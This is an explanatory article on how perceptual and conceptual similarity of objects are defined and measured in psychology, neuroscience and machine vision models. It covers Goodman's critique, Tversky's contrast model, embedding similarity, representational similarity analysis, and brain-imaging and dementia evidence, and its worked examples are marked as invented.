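# Perceptual and conceptual similarity of objects, in people and in machine representations

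## What does it mean to say that two objects are similar?

Similarity is the degree to which two things are alike. Psychologists use it to explain how people sort objects into categories, recognise what they have seen before and guess the properties of unfamiliar things. Researchers in machine vision use it to test whether a computer model groups images as people do. Two objects can be alike in properties people can see, such as shape, size, colour and texture (perceptual similarity), or in properties people know about, such as use, usual location and kind (conceptual similarity). For example, a lemon looks rather like a tennis ball, but it is a fruit, like a banana.

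It is not obvious whether the lemon is more similar to the ball or to the banana, and some philosophers have doubted that the question has an answer.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). If two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. The natural fix is to count shared properties, so that a and b are more alike than c and d if a and b share more properties than c and d do.

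Goodman showed that counting shared properties fails as well. He treated a property as a class of things, so that "red" is the class of red things, and he let any collection of things be a class. In a universe of n things, a class that contains both a and b may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so any two things share 2^(n−2) classes. In a universe of five objects, a lemon and a banana share eight properties, and so do a lemon and a fire engine.

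Most of these classes are not properties that anyone cares about, but Goodman argued that counting only the important ones would not help, because importance changes with every change of context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and owner. For Goodman, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". Naming the respect in which two bags are similar removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant, because saying that they are similar in having the same destination is just saying that they have the same destination.

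### The reply from psychology

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accepted that similarity is flexible but denied that it is arbitrary. They argued that the process of comparing two things largely determines the respects in which they are judged similar.

In one of their experiments, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. One drawing in each set was ambiguous. For example, one had a bump on the right that could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Students tended to describe it as having three prongs when it appeared beside a three-pronged figure, but four when it appeared beside a four-pronged one, where they often listed a warped prong as a difference. For each ambiguous set, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the companion drawing and 4.86 contradicted it. The pattern reversed for drawings whose features were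 clear, and students mostly mentioned what set the drawing apart. So when a drawing was ambiguous, people's interpretation of it depended on what they compared it with.

In a second experiment, sixty-three students rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 (not similar at all) to 9. "Black" and "white" scored 2.2 when they appeared alone and 4.0 when "red" was also on the screen. Medin and colleagues suggested that the opposition between black and white stands out when they are on their own, and that adding red makes their shared lack of hue count for more. They compared similarity to a pair of yoked chameleons, each constraining the other's colour.

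They also thought Goodman had missed the purpose of similarity statements. People usually combine many properties into one judgment, and how they do so is a question for experiment. A person who says that X is like Y without saying in what respect also lets the listener expect them to share other properties that neither speaker nor listener has noticed yet.

The reply means that psychologists can still study similarity, but a similarity score applies only to a particular comparison, made among particular objects under a particular instruction. Changing the objects or the instruction may change the score.

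### Similarity as closeness in a space

The older of the two classic formal accounts treats each object as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties, such as size or brightness. The closer the points, the more similar the objects. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and Robert Nosofsky added weights for attention. In its simplest form the combined formula is:

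s(a, b) = exp(−c · d(a, b)), where d(a, b) = Σ wₖ |aₖ − bₖ|

Here aₖ and bₖ are the positions of the two objects on dimension k, and wₖ is the share of attention that dimension k receives; the shares add up to 1. The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls. (This version adds up the differences along each dimension. Another common version uses straight-line distance.)

In an invented example, each object has a position on elongation and a position on use, where 0 is food and 1 is sport. The lemon is at (0.2, 0), the tennis ball at (0, 1) and the banana at (1, 0), and c is 1. If 80% of attention goes to elongation, the lemon's distance is 0.36 to the ball and 0.64 to the banana, which gives similarities of 0.70 and 0.53. If 80% goes to use, the distances become 0.84 and 0.16, and the similarities 0.43 and 0.85. Changing the weights changes the lemon's nearest neighbour from the ball to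 the banana, even though the objects' positions stay the same. In this account, Goodman's "respects" are the dimensions and their weights.

Shepard and Kannappan describe a reason for the exponential shape. An animal that learns one berry is edible can assume that the berry lies in some region of the space where all berries are edible, but it doesn't know how large that region is or where it ends. The further away a second berry lies, the fewer of the possible regions contain both. Shepard derived a nearly exponential curve from this assumption. The evidence at first came from simple laboratory stimuli. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the law on three sets of natural images, with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States, and found that it held there too.

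### Similarity as shared and distinctive features

The psychologist Amos Tversky thought distance was the wrong starting point for describing similarity. A distance must be the same in both directions, and the direct route between two points can never be longer than a detour. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) cast doubt on whether similarity meets either requirement. Tversky adapted an example from William James to challenge the second. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

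His alternative, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features. Let A be the features of object a, and B those of object b. Then:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

The first term covers the features that both objects have, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β weight the three terms. Shared features increase similarity, and features that only one object has reduce it.

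The model allows similarity to be asymmetric. Tversky assumed that when people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so a's distinctive features count for more than b's (α is greater than β). A less prominent object is therefore more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Of 69 Israeli students he asked, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. That result concerns wording, but students also gave higher similarity ratings, on average across 21 pairs of countries, when the more prominent country came second. The effect on ratings is probably small. When Medin and colleagues had students rate 17 pairs of words in both orders, the two averages for a pair differed by about one point on a 20-point scale, and not always in a consistent direction.

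Context effects can be much larger. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one option.

| Options offered | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

The countries divide naturally by political system when Poland is in the set, which groups Austria with Sweden, and by geography when Norway is there instead, which groups Austria with Hungary. Tversky concluded that a feature gains weight when it helps sort the objects being compared into groups. The shift for Austria was unusually large; the average over all 20 sets of countries was 9 percentage points.

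The distance formula can account for such shifts if its attention weights change with the context. It needs another term to produce asymmetry, because |aₖ − bₖ| = |bₖ − aₖ|. Tversky himself regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, and most work with vision models relies on it.

Both accounts need someone to supply the dimensions or features. Psychologists long avoided this problem by using simple artificial figures. They could also recover dimensions from people's similarity judgments with multidimensional scaling, which arranges objects in a space so that the distances between them match how dissimilar people judge them to be. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths point out in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* that the number of pairs to judge soon becomes unmanageable as objects are added, and that the resulting space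 has no place for a new object that nobody has judged. A neural network trained on photographs has neither problem, because it can turn any image into a list of numbers.

### How a model's representation yields a similarity

That list of numbers is the image's representation, or embedding. It usually comes from one of the last layers of the network and places the image at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Few of these dimensions have an obvious meaning by themselves, but researchers can still calculate how close two images are in the space.

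The simplest measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For x = (3, 4) and y = (6, 8) it is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. The dot product depends on the lengths of the lists, treated as vectors, as well as on how closely their directions agree. The dot product of x with itself is 25, so on this measure x is more similar to y than to itself. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths, here 5 and 10. That gives 50/50 = 1, the highest possible value, because x and y point in the same direction. Lists at right angles score 0, and lists that point in opposite directions score −1. If every list is first scaled to length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, and ranking pairs from most to least similar gives the same order by cosine as by straight-line distance.

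These measures track human judgment to some degree. A 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, cites work from 2018 that found significant correlations between people's similarity judgments and the dot products of a network's final-layer representations.

A fixed embedding gives each pair of images the same similarity in every context, but people's judgments of similarity depend on what else is in view. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) restored something like Nosofsky's weights. They used a separate context image to compute a matrix that stretches some directions of the space and shrinks others before the dot product. In one example, the images were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model without context paired the cart with the canoe, as vehicles,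 and left out the dog. When the context was a picture of a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model left out the canoe. Over the whole test, adding context improved accuracy by up to 15%.

### How researchers collect human judgments

There are three common ways to ask people about similarity.

- **Ratings.** People give each pair a number, for example from 1 to 20. The method is direct, but what counts as "highly similar" shifts with the other pairs on the list, as the black and white ratings showed.
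- **Arrangement.** People drag pictures around a screen and put similar ones close together. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, had 16 people arrange 96 photographs in this way. Each person began with the full set and went on to smaller subsets, and the researchers combined the distances from all the arrangements. This covers many pairs quickly, though a flat screen can show only two dimensions at a time.
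- **Odd-one-out.** People see three objects and choose the one that fits least. The other two count as the most similar pair. Nobody has to interpret a scale, and the third object provides a context. The drawback is the number of possible trials: 96 objects make 142,880 triplets, so large collections such as THINGS, with its 1,854 object concepts, can cover only a fraction.

Researchers can also apply the odd-one-out test to a model. They compute the similarity of each of the three pairs, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining object as the model's choice.

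Different similarity tasks do not measure exactly the same thing. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which similarity ratings correlated only modestly (−0.59) with the time people took to tell two stimuli apart. Tversky asked one group of students which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and another group which pair was more different. Both groups chose the two Germanys more often. He attributed this to people attending more to common features when judging similarity than when judging difference.

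### Comparing people with models

People's judgments and a model's embeddings come in different forms, so researchers cannot compare them number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares two tables. One lists how similar people find every pair in a set of objects, and the other lists how similar the same pairs are in the model. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

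Take four objects, which make six pairs. The numbers are invented, and rank 1 is the least similar pair.

| Pair | People's rating (0–10) | Rank | Model's cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, banana | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Lemon, tennis ball | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Lemon, racket | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Banana, tennis ball | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Banana, racket | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Tennis ball, racket | 9 | 6 | 0.3 | 2 |

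The differences between the ranks are 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 22. The usual formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 22)/(6 × 35) = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the ball and racket, which people group together because they are used together. The model does not group them. Without that pair, the correlation is 0.90.

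An overall score can also obscure differences between kinds of pairs in real data. Mur and colleagues compared people's similarity judgments of 96 photographs with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects. The correlation was 0.39 over all pairs, 0.34 for pairs of animate things, 0.19 for pairs of inanimate things, and −0.16 for pairs with one of each. A good part of the overall agreement therefore came from the broad division between animate and inanimate things.

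A model's score is also hard to interpret unless we know the highest score it could have reached. People disagree, so no model can match all of their answers. The highest score possible given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling. If 70% of people choose the banana as the odd one out in a triplet, a model that always gives a single answer can match at most 70% of their answers. If the most popular choice in a second triplet gets 50%, the ceiling over the two is 60%. A model that scores 55% is then close to the ceiling, even though 55% looks low by itself. Guessing would give 33%. For RSA, researchers often estimate the ceiling by correlating each person's table with the average table of everyone else.

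The ceiling counts all disagreement as noise, but some of it may come from participants consistently judging similarity in different ways. Suppose half the participants compare a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball by looks and leave out the banana, while the other half compare them by kind and leave out the ball. The ceiling for that triplet is 50%, even if every participant would give the same answer the next day.

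## What separates looking alike from being alike in use or place?

Perceptual similarity covers only properties that people can see in the object itself, while conceptual similarity covers what they know about its kind and its typical use and location. Many papers call conceptual similarity "semantic similarity", but "semantic" has more than one meaning. According to *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 52 scholars, linguists usually use the word to refer to the meanings of words, while memory researchers usually use it to refer to concepts.

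The words "in the object itself" matter because people can also see an object's use and location. They can watch a player hit a tennis ball or notice one lying on a court, but neither fact is visible in the ball. A rough test is whether someone who had never seen such an object could report the property after looking at the object on its own. A person who had never seen a lemon could report that it is yellow, but not that people squeeze it over fish.

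"Typical" also needs a definition, because a shoe can hold a door open, but that is not what shoes are for. Researchers usually ask people to list an object's properties and keep the ones that come up often. *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* describes a collection by the psychologists Cree and McRae, in which 30 students listed properties for each of 541 concepts, and only properties given by at least five students counted.

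### Use, place and kind

Two objects can be alike in kind, use or place, the three parts of conceptual similarity, without being alike in the other two or in appearance. A candle and an electric torch share a use, because both give light, but one is a stick of wax and the other has a battery and a bulb. A toothbrush and a shower share a place, the bathroom, though they look nothing alike and are different kinds of thing. A lemon and a banana share a kind, because both are fruit.

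Psychologists call the relation between the lemon and the banana taxonomic, and the relation between the toothbrush and the shower thematic. Thematically related things occur together in a place or an activity, often because they differ. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* contrasts chalk and a blackboard, which are thematically related, with chalk and a marker, which are taxonomically related. A person writing with chalk needs a blackboard but has little use for a marker, which does the same job as the chalk.

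Chalk and a blackboard are similar in that both are found in classrooms, and location can be treated as a property of an object like any other. Sadeghi, McClelland and Hoffman (2015), in *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, measured this kind of similarity from 15,875 photographs in which one person had labelled the objects. They counted how often each of 921 objects appeared in each photograph, gave less weight to objects that appear in many photographs, and compressed each object's counts into a list of 70 numbers. They then compared the lists by cosine, so two objects score highly if they appear in similar scenes.

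When people list properties, fences and gates end up close to furniture, because all are man-made and often wooden. In the photographs, fences and gates were similar to each other but not to furniture. Pieces of furniture were not very similar to one another either, presumably because desks stand in offices and dressers in bedrooms. The dresser was somewhat related to clothes, and farm animals were related to fences and gates, but elephants were not. Place and kind still overlapped a good deal, since fruits, vehicles and clothes each formed a group in both sets of data.

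Kind is the hardest of the three to separate from appearance. Sadeghi and colleagues cite a study which found that members of the same category most often share perceptual features. Kind also overlaps with use, since calling something a vehicle or a tool says roughly what it is for. *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, which covers 995 objects, excludes labels of kind such as "is a mammal" on the grounds that they are not usually considered true semantic features. Without kind, though, a measure of conceptual similarity would miss the obvious fact that a lemon and a banana are both fruit.

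In ordinary life, objects that look alike also tend to have similar uses and be found in similar places. *In sight, in mind* (Aly, 2018) gives the example of a couch and a futon, which are similar in both appearance and function. If someone calls them similar, we can't tell which of the two they mean. Pairs like a lemon and a tennis ball are useful to researchers because they look alike but have different uses.

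### The lemon, the ball and the banana

The features and numbers in the following example are invented. Each object gets a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every feature it lacks.

| Object | Appearance: round, yellow, hand-sized, elongated | Knowledge: eaten, kept in a kitchen, hit in a game, found on a court |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Tennis ball | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
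| Banana | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

The lemon and the ball have identical appearance lists, so their cosine is 1. The lemon and the banana share two features, yellow and hand-sized, so their dot product is 2. Each list contains three 1s and has length √3, so the cosine is 2/(√3 × √3) = 2/3. The ball and the banana also score 2/3. The lemon and the ball are therefore the most similar pair, and the banana is the odd one out.

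When compared by knowledge, the lemon and the banana have identical lists and score 1, while the ball shares nothing with either and scores 0 with both, so the ball is now the odd one out. Adding "is a fruit" to the list would not change these three scores.

Most people presumably use some of each. Suppose knowledge gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and appearance gets the rest, 1 − w. The combined similarity of each pair is then:

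| Pair | Appearance | Knowledge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, ball | 1 | 0 | 1 − w |
| Lemon, banana | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 + w/3 |
| Ball, banana | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 − 2w/3 |

The ball and the banana are never the most similar pair, so the odd one out depends on which of the other two pairs scores higher. Their scores are equal when 1 − w = 2/3 + w/3, which gives w = 1/4 and a score of 0.75 for both. The banana is the odd one out when w is below 1/4, and the ball is when w is above it. Someone who gives appearance 70% of the weight would still leave out the ball, so a choice that agrees with knowledge does not show that the person relied mostly on knowledge.

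The similarity score also depends on how the features are worded. A racket is found on a court, but players use it to hit the ball and don't hit the racket itself, so its knowledge list is (0, 0, 0, 1) and its cosine with the ball is 0.71. If "hit in a game" were changed to "used in tennis", the racket and the ball would have identical lists and a cosine of 1.

### Properties close to the line

In a black-and-white photograph of a lemon, the viewer knows that the lemon is yellow but cannot see it. If "yellow" therefore moves from the appearance list to the knowledge list, the lemon's similarity to the banana by appearance falls to 1/2, and its similarity to the ball by knowledge rises to 1/3. The weight at which the answer flips rises from 1/4 to 3/7 (about 0.43). All three objects are yellow, so the feature makes the banana more similar to the lemon when it counts as appearance, and the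 ball more similar when it counts as knowledge.

Knowing an object's colour may also affect similarity judgments less than seeing it does. People who have been blind from birth learn the colours of many things from language. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, cite a study in which blind people knew facts such as that apples are red but, unlike sighted people, did not use colour to judge how similar fruits and vegetables were. Among the scholars behind the glossary, Asifa Majid asked whether visual concepts would have to count as concrete for sighted people and abstract for blind people. Marina Bedny argued that seemingly sensory concepts such as colour are abstract, because people born blind understand colour well and reason about it.

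Anyone standing next to an elephant and a mouse can see which is bigger, but in photographs the mouse may fill the frame while the elephant takes up a corner. Viewers then have to rely mostly on what they know about the animals' sizes. In the worked example, "hand-sized" is an appearance feature only if the objects are on a table or the picture shows their scale. If both "yellow" and "hand-sized" move to the knowledge list, the answer flips at w = 2/3 instead of 1/4, even though the objects are the same.

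People find it hard to ignore the real-world size of objects. When they have to say which of two images is larger, they are usually slower if the larger image shows the object that is smaller in real life. Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, notes that a small part of this effect remains when researchers alter the images so that nobody can recognise the objects. This may be because some visible features are more common in certain kinds of object, as straight edges and corners are in buildings. A photograph may therefore contain some clues to an object's real size, even without a ruler or a background to show scale.

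People can see an object's gloss and grain, but they often have to infer what it is made of. A plastic spoon with a metallic coating may look like steel. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* (Martin, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) removed descriptions of form and colour from its lists of conceptual features, but gives "made of plastic" as an example of one. That seems reasonable. Another example, "has teeth" for a comb, is harder to defend, because anyone can see the teeth. It makes more sense to treat visible parts and surface texture as appearance, and the substance underneath as knowledge.

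The glossary by Reilly and colleagues distinguishes grasping an object from using it. A person can grasp even an unfamiliar object appropriately from its structure alone, but needs knowledge of that kind of object to use it skilfully. Someone who had never seen a corkscrew could see from its handle where to hold it without guessing that it opens bottles. A handle is therefore part of how an object looks, and knowing what the object is for is a separate matter of knowledge.

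### Animacy

Animacy, or being an animal or person rather than a lifeless thing, is harder to classify as perceptual or conceptual. It is conceptual because it concerns what kind of thing something is. But it also passes the rough test for a visible property, because someone who had never seen an okapi could tell at a glance that it was an animal.

One explanation is that people see only the shapes and textures that animals tend to have, and infer the rest. For example, animals are generally curvier than manufactured things, and earlier researchers suggested that this explains why animacy affects how quickly people find things in a display. To test whether animacy matters beyond such features, researchers need images that differ in animacy but not in shape or texture.

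Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used an AI image generator to make "visual anagrams", pictures that show one thing upright and another when rotated. They generated several thousand and chose six: dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat. The dog and the boot are made of the same pixels, rotated by 90 degrees.

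In the memory experiments, people saw five pictures for one second. Three seconds later, the pictures reappeared with one replaced, and people had to find the change. A rabbit might be replaced by a dog, or by a boot made from the same image as the dog. People noticed the change more often when an animate thing replaced an inanimate one, or the reverse. In the search experiments, people looked for one picture among others and found it faster when it differed from the rest in animacy.

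| Experiment | Participants analysed | Task | Advantage when animacy differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 28 and 28 | Find which of five pictures changed | 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points |
| 3 and 4 | 29 and 30 | Locate a picture among six | 108 and 124 milliseconds |
| 5 and 6 | 30 and 29 | Say whether a picture is present | 94 and 79 milliseconds |
| 7 | 145 | The same, with pictures or with blobs | Pictures 76, blobs 2 milliseconds |
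| 8 | 30 | The same, with pictures or with words | Pictures 114, words −6 milliseconds |

The last two experiments tested alternative explanations. Rotating a picture changes its orientation and its proportions on the screen, so in experiment 7 Boger and Firestone filled in the outlines to make featureless blobs with the same orientations and proportions. The advantage disappeared. In experiment 8 they replaced the pictures with words such as "dog" and "boot" and again found no advantage, so reading an animal's name was not enough to produce the effect.

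The blobs do not rule out every effect of rotation. A reviewer of Boger and Firestone gave the example of a square, which becomes a diamond when turned 45 degrees. Rotation also changes the direction of the lines inside an object, and the blobs lose those lines, preserving only the rough outline.

Davis found a similar problem in an earlier set of anagrams by the same researchers, which showed a large animal or object one way up and a small one the other way. Rotating the picture from the small one to the large one always raised its centre of mass. Davis made plain silhouettes with similar outlines and asked people which of two was larger. They were still about 9 milliseconds slower when the larger silhouette had the lower centre of mass, compared with an effect of 21 milliseconds in the original experiment. Davis concluded that centre of mass contributed to the original result but cannot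 currently account for most of it. The objection is weaker against the animacy experiments, where the blobs had practically no effect on search times.

A more serious limitation is that the six inanimate things are all man-made and the six animate ones are all natural, so people may be responding to that difference instead of animacy. Boger and Firestone accept this possibility and suggest trying rocks, trees and lakes, which are natural but inanimate. Either way, the visual system would be responding to a high-level property beyond the shapes and textures that usually go with it.

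The experiments measured memory and search, not judgments of similarity, so they do not show that people would rate the dog as more like the rabbit than the boot is. But they show that "what people can see" has two possible meanings, and researchers who compare images need to decide which they intend. The phrase can mean what someone could measure in the image, in which case the dog and the boot differ only in rotation and their difference in animacy is conceptual. It can also mean what the visual system responds to, and then animacy may well be perceptual.

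### Is the line sharp?

Some psychologists expect cases like animacy because they think seeing and knowing were never cleanly divided. *Reuniting perception and conception* (Goldstone and Barsalou, 1998) argued that conceptual thought is grounded in perception. Opponents of this view held that the mind thinks abstractly in symbols that are separate from the senses, much as the word "lemon" looks nothing like a lemon.

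They argue, in part, that perception can do much of what these symbols were supposed to do. It can combine familiar elements into new ones, as when someone imagines a purple lemon. A mental picture also contains information that nobody has to spell out. For example, picturing a lemon next to a melon includes their relative sizes. Perception readily gives an impression of overall similarity, which is what people need to form many everyday categories. More sophisticated ideas often start from simple likeness in looks.

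Goldstone and Barsalou also argued that perception and conceptual knowledge influence each other. People simulate seeing things even in tasks that don't explicitly require perception. Someone asked whether a toothbrush would fit in a mug, for example, may picture the two together. Perceptual similarity also changes as people learn which distinctions matter. Two mushrooms that look the same to a beginner may look different to someone who knows that one is poisonous. Barsalou has argued elsewhere that a theory of knowledge based on perception can account for a fully functional conceptual system, including abstract concepts.

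Evidence from the brain can support either a continuum between visual and conceptual similarity or a distinction between them. Clarke and Tyler (2015), in *Understanding What We See*, describe recognition as a gradual transformation, which seems to fit a continuum. The brain can separate broad categories such as animals and tools within about 150 milliseconds, but information about the specific object becomes available only after about 200. In the same line of work, however, adding semantic features to a model of visual processing explained brain activity that the visual model could not explain alone. Clarke and Tyler also point out that models based only on visual properties could not capture that an apple is more closely related to a banana than to a ball, even though the apple looks more like the ball.

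The best evidence for distinguishing between seeing how objects look and knowing what they are comes from people who lose one ability and not the other. Semantic dementia gradually destroys conceptual knowledge. According to Martin and colleagues, patients tend to confuse objects that are conceptually related but look different, and not objects that look alike but are unrelated. In healthy people, Martin and colleagues found that some brain regions reflected how objects look, others reflected knowledge about them, and one, the perirhinal cortex, reflected both.

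Mamus and colleagues asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth and 30 who were sighted to list the features of animals and objects. The two groups shared a great deal of knowledge, so people can learn much about objects without seeing them. But the groups differed in the finer details, especially for animals, which suggests that sight shapes some of that knowledge.

Much of this disagreement is about how the mind stores knowledge, and the definitions at the start of this section don't depend on the answer. Even if a person remembers what a racket is for by replaying the sight and feel of a swing, the racket's use is still a different fact from its shape. The racket and the ball can also be found on the same court without both being round. Goldstone and Barsalou themselves allow that separating perceptual similarity from higher-level thought may sometimes be justified.

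If learning changes how things look to people, even their ratings of pure appearance will partly reflect what they know. The beginner and the expert might both follow the instructions and still give the two mushrooms different scores for visual likeness. A perceptual similarity score therefore depends partly on who gave it, and researchers can't assume that telling people to judge only by looks will keep their knowledge out of the score.

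## Can the two kinds of similarity be measured apart?

A horse looks more like a donkey than like a dolphin, and it is also closer to a donkey in where it lives and what people use it for. If a person or a brain region groups the horse with the donkey, the grouping fits both kinds of similarity equally well. Martin and colleagues use these animals to illustrate why it was hard to tell from earlier studies which kind of similarity explained the results. The problem is common because related animals have similar bodies, and things made for the same job often need the same shape.

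Suppose that, for some set of objects, a table of how similar they look correlates at 0.8 with a table of how similar they are in what people know about them. A model that reproduced the looks table exactly would also correlate at 0.8 with the knowledge table, even if it had no information about what the objects are used for or where they are found. Researchers can remove the overlap statistically, but that leaves only 36% of the variation in the knowledge table (1 − 0.8²), and much of it may come from a few unusual pairs. It is better to choose objects for which the two tables do not correlate.

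### Forty objects that break the link

Martin and colleagues began with a chain of 80 object names in which neighbours were similar either perceptually or conceptually, but not both. One stretch ran bullet, gun, hairdryer, comb. A bullet belongs with a gun but doesn't look like one. A gun looks like a hairdryer but is conceptually unrelated to it, and a hairdryer belongs with a comb but has a different shape. They built the chain from their own impressions, so they then had to check it against other people's judgments.

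To measure visual similarity, the researchers asked 1,185 people to rate how similar the objects in a pair looked, using a five-point scale. Each person rated 40 of the 3,160 possible pairs of the 80 objects, so every pair received 15 ratings. A separate group of 1,600 people, 20 per object, listed up to 15 features of the object they were given. The features listed for both the hairdryer and the comb included "used to style hair" and "found in salons". The researchers kept the 723 features that at least four people had given for an object, removed the 58 that described form or colour, and compared the remaining lists using cosine similarity.

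They then picked 40 of the 80 objects, each with at least one partner that it resembled only in looks and another that it resembled only in meaning. Over all 780 pairs, the two tables were practically unrelated (correlation 0.01). Restoring the features for form and colour made no difference. People may leave out most of what they can see when they describe an object, which is a good reason to ask about looks separately.

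The correlation here is Kendall's tau, which compares every two pairs of objects to see whether both tables put them in the same order. It is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. In the invented table for the lemon, banana, tennis ball and racket, people and the model agree on 10 of the 15 comparisons and disagree on 5, so tau is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Ties are neither agreements nor disagreements, but they are included in the total. In many of the 780 pairs, the two objects share no features, so these pairs tie at zero and even a perfect match would score well below 1.

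The two kinds of similarity can therefore be measured separately, at least for objects chosen for that purpose. The near-zero correlation describes only these 40 objects.

### A word model mixes the two

Collecting feature lists from 1,600 people is slow, and a language model is a faster way to measure similarity. Martin and colleagues tried word2vec, a program that had learned 300 numbers for each word from about 100 billion words of news. Its similarities correlated with the knowledge table (tau 0.11), as they should have, but also with the looks table (tau 0.04). Both correlations were statistically significant.

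For example, the gun and the hairdryer shared no features, so their conceptual similarity was 0, but people rated them fairly similar in looks (0.58 after rescaling). Word2vec gave them a similarity of 0.16. Its scores probably reflect appearance because people write about how things look as well as what they are for. A researcher who uses word similarity to measure meaning may therefore attribute to meaning an effect that comes partly from looks.

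### What the brain scans found

The researchers then scanned the brains of 16 people as they read the 40 names and answered yes-or-no questions about them. In half the blocks of trials, the questions were about looks, such as whether the object was angular or dark. In the other half, they were about matters such as whether it was living, manufactured or a tool. The researchers used RSA to compare the activity in each brain region with the two tables.

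The table below gives the average tau for each comparison. Bold marks the results that remained significant after a correction for making 16 comparisons.

| Region | Questions about looks: match to looks | Questions about looks: match to knowledge | Conceptual questions: match to looks | Conceptual questions: match to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral occipital cortex | **0.045** | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
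| Parahippocampal cortex | 0.005 | 0.009 | −0.008 | **0.046** |
| Temporal pole | 0.006 | **0.035** | 0.0005 | **0.050** |
| Perirhinal cortex | **0.052** | **0.036** | **0.035** | **0.057** |

Activity in the lateral occipital cortex, which processes visual form, matched the visual similarity table only while people answered questions about looks, and activity in the parahippocampal cortex matched the conceptual similarity table only while they answered conceptual questions. The temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, matched the conceptual table during both kinds of question. The perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the same lobe, matched both tables during both kinds of question.

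All of these correlations are tiny, as noise in the brain scans and the many ties both lower them. The statistical test checks only whether a correlation was consistently above zero across the 16 people. A positive result shows that a region carries some information about looks or meaning, but that information may account for little of the region's activity.

The results for the temporal pole and the perirhinal cortex suggest that instructions alone cannot separate the two kinds of similarity. Both regions reflected what people knew about the objects even when the questions were about shape and colour. Martin and colleagues could detect this only because the two tables were unrelated. With horses and donkeys, which are alike in both ways, the same activity would have looked like a response to appearance.

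Using word2vec instead of the feature lists would have changed one of the conclusions. Word2vec similarities matched activity in the lateral occipital cortex during questions about appearance (0.028), but similarities from the feature lists did not. A region that processes form would therefore have seemed to carry information about meaning.

It is less clear whether the perirhinal cortex combines looks and meaning or keeps them separate. A whole-brain search found one small cluster, in the left perirhinal cortex, that matched both tables during both kinds of question. But Aly points out that a scanner cannot identify individual neurons, so the cluster might contain one set of cells for looks intermingled with another for meaning.

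The experiment also could not separate the parts of conceptual similarity. A comb and a hairdryer have the same use and are found in the same places, so the parahippocampal result could come from either. Earlier work had linked that region to objects that occur together, and Martin and colleagues say testing this would need a different set of objects.

The experiment's biggest limit is that people read words and never saw the objects, whether they were rating looks, listing features or lying in the scanner. Martin and colleagues chose words deliberately, because a picture of a hairdryer shows its shape but not its use, which would have given looks an advantage. The written word "hairdryer" resembles neither a gun nor a comb, so both kinds of similarity had to come from memory. The looks ratings therefore measure how alike people remember guns and hairdryers to be. Photographs of the two might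 look more or less alike, depending on the angle and the particular gun, so the experiment doesn't show how much looks and meaning each contribute when someone compares photographs.

### Semantic dementia

Brain scans show which regions carry information, but not whether a person needs those regions to tell objects apart. Brain damage is better evidence of that. In semantic dementia, the anterior temporal lobes lose the most tissue, and the loss is earliest and most severe in the left temporal pole. As patients' knowledge fades, they tend to confuse a hairdryer with a comb, which is also used on hair, but not with a gun, which has a similar shape.

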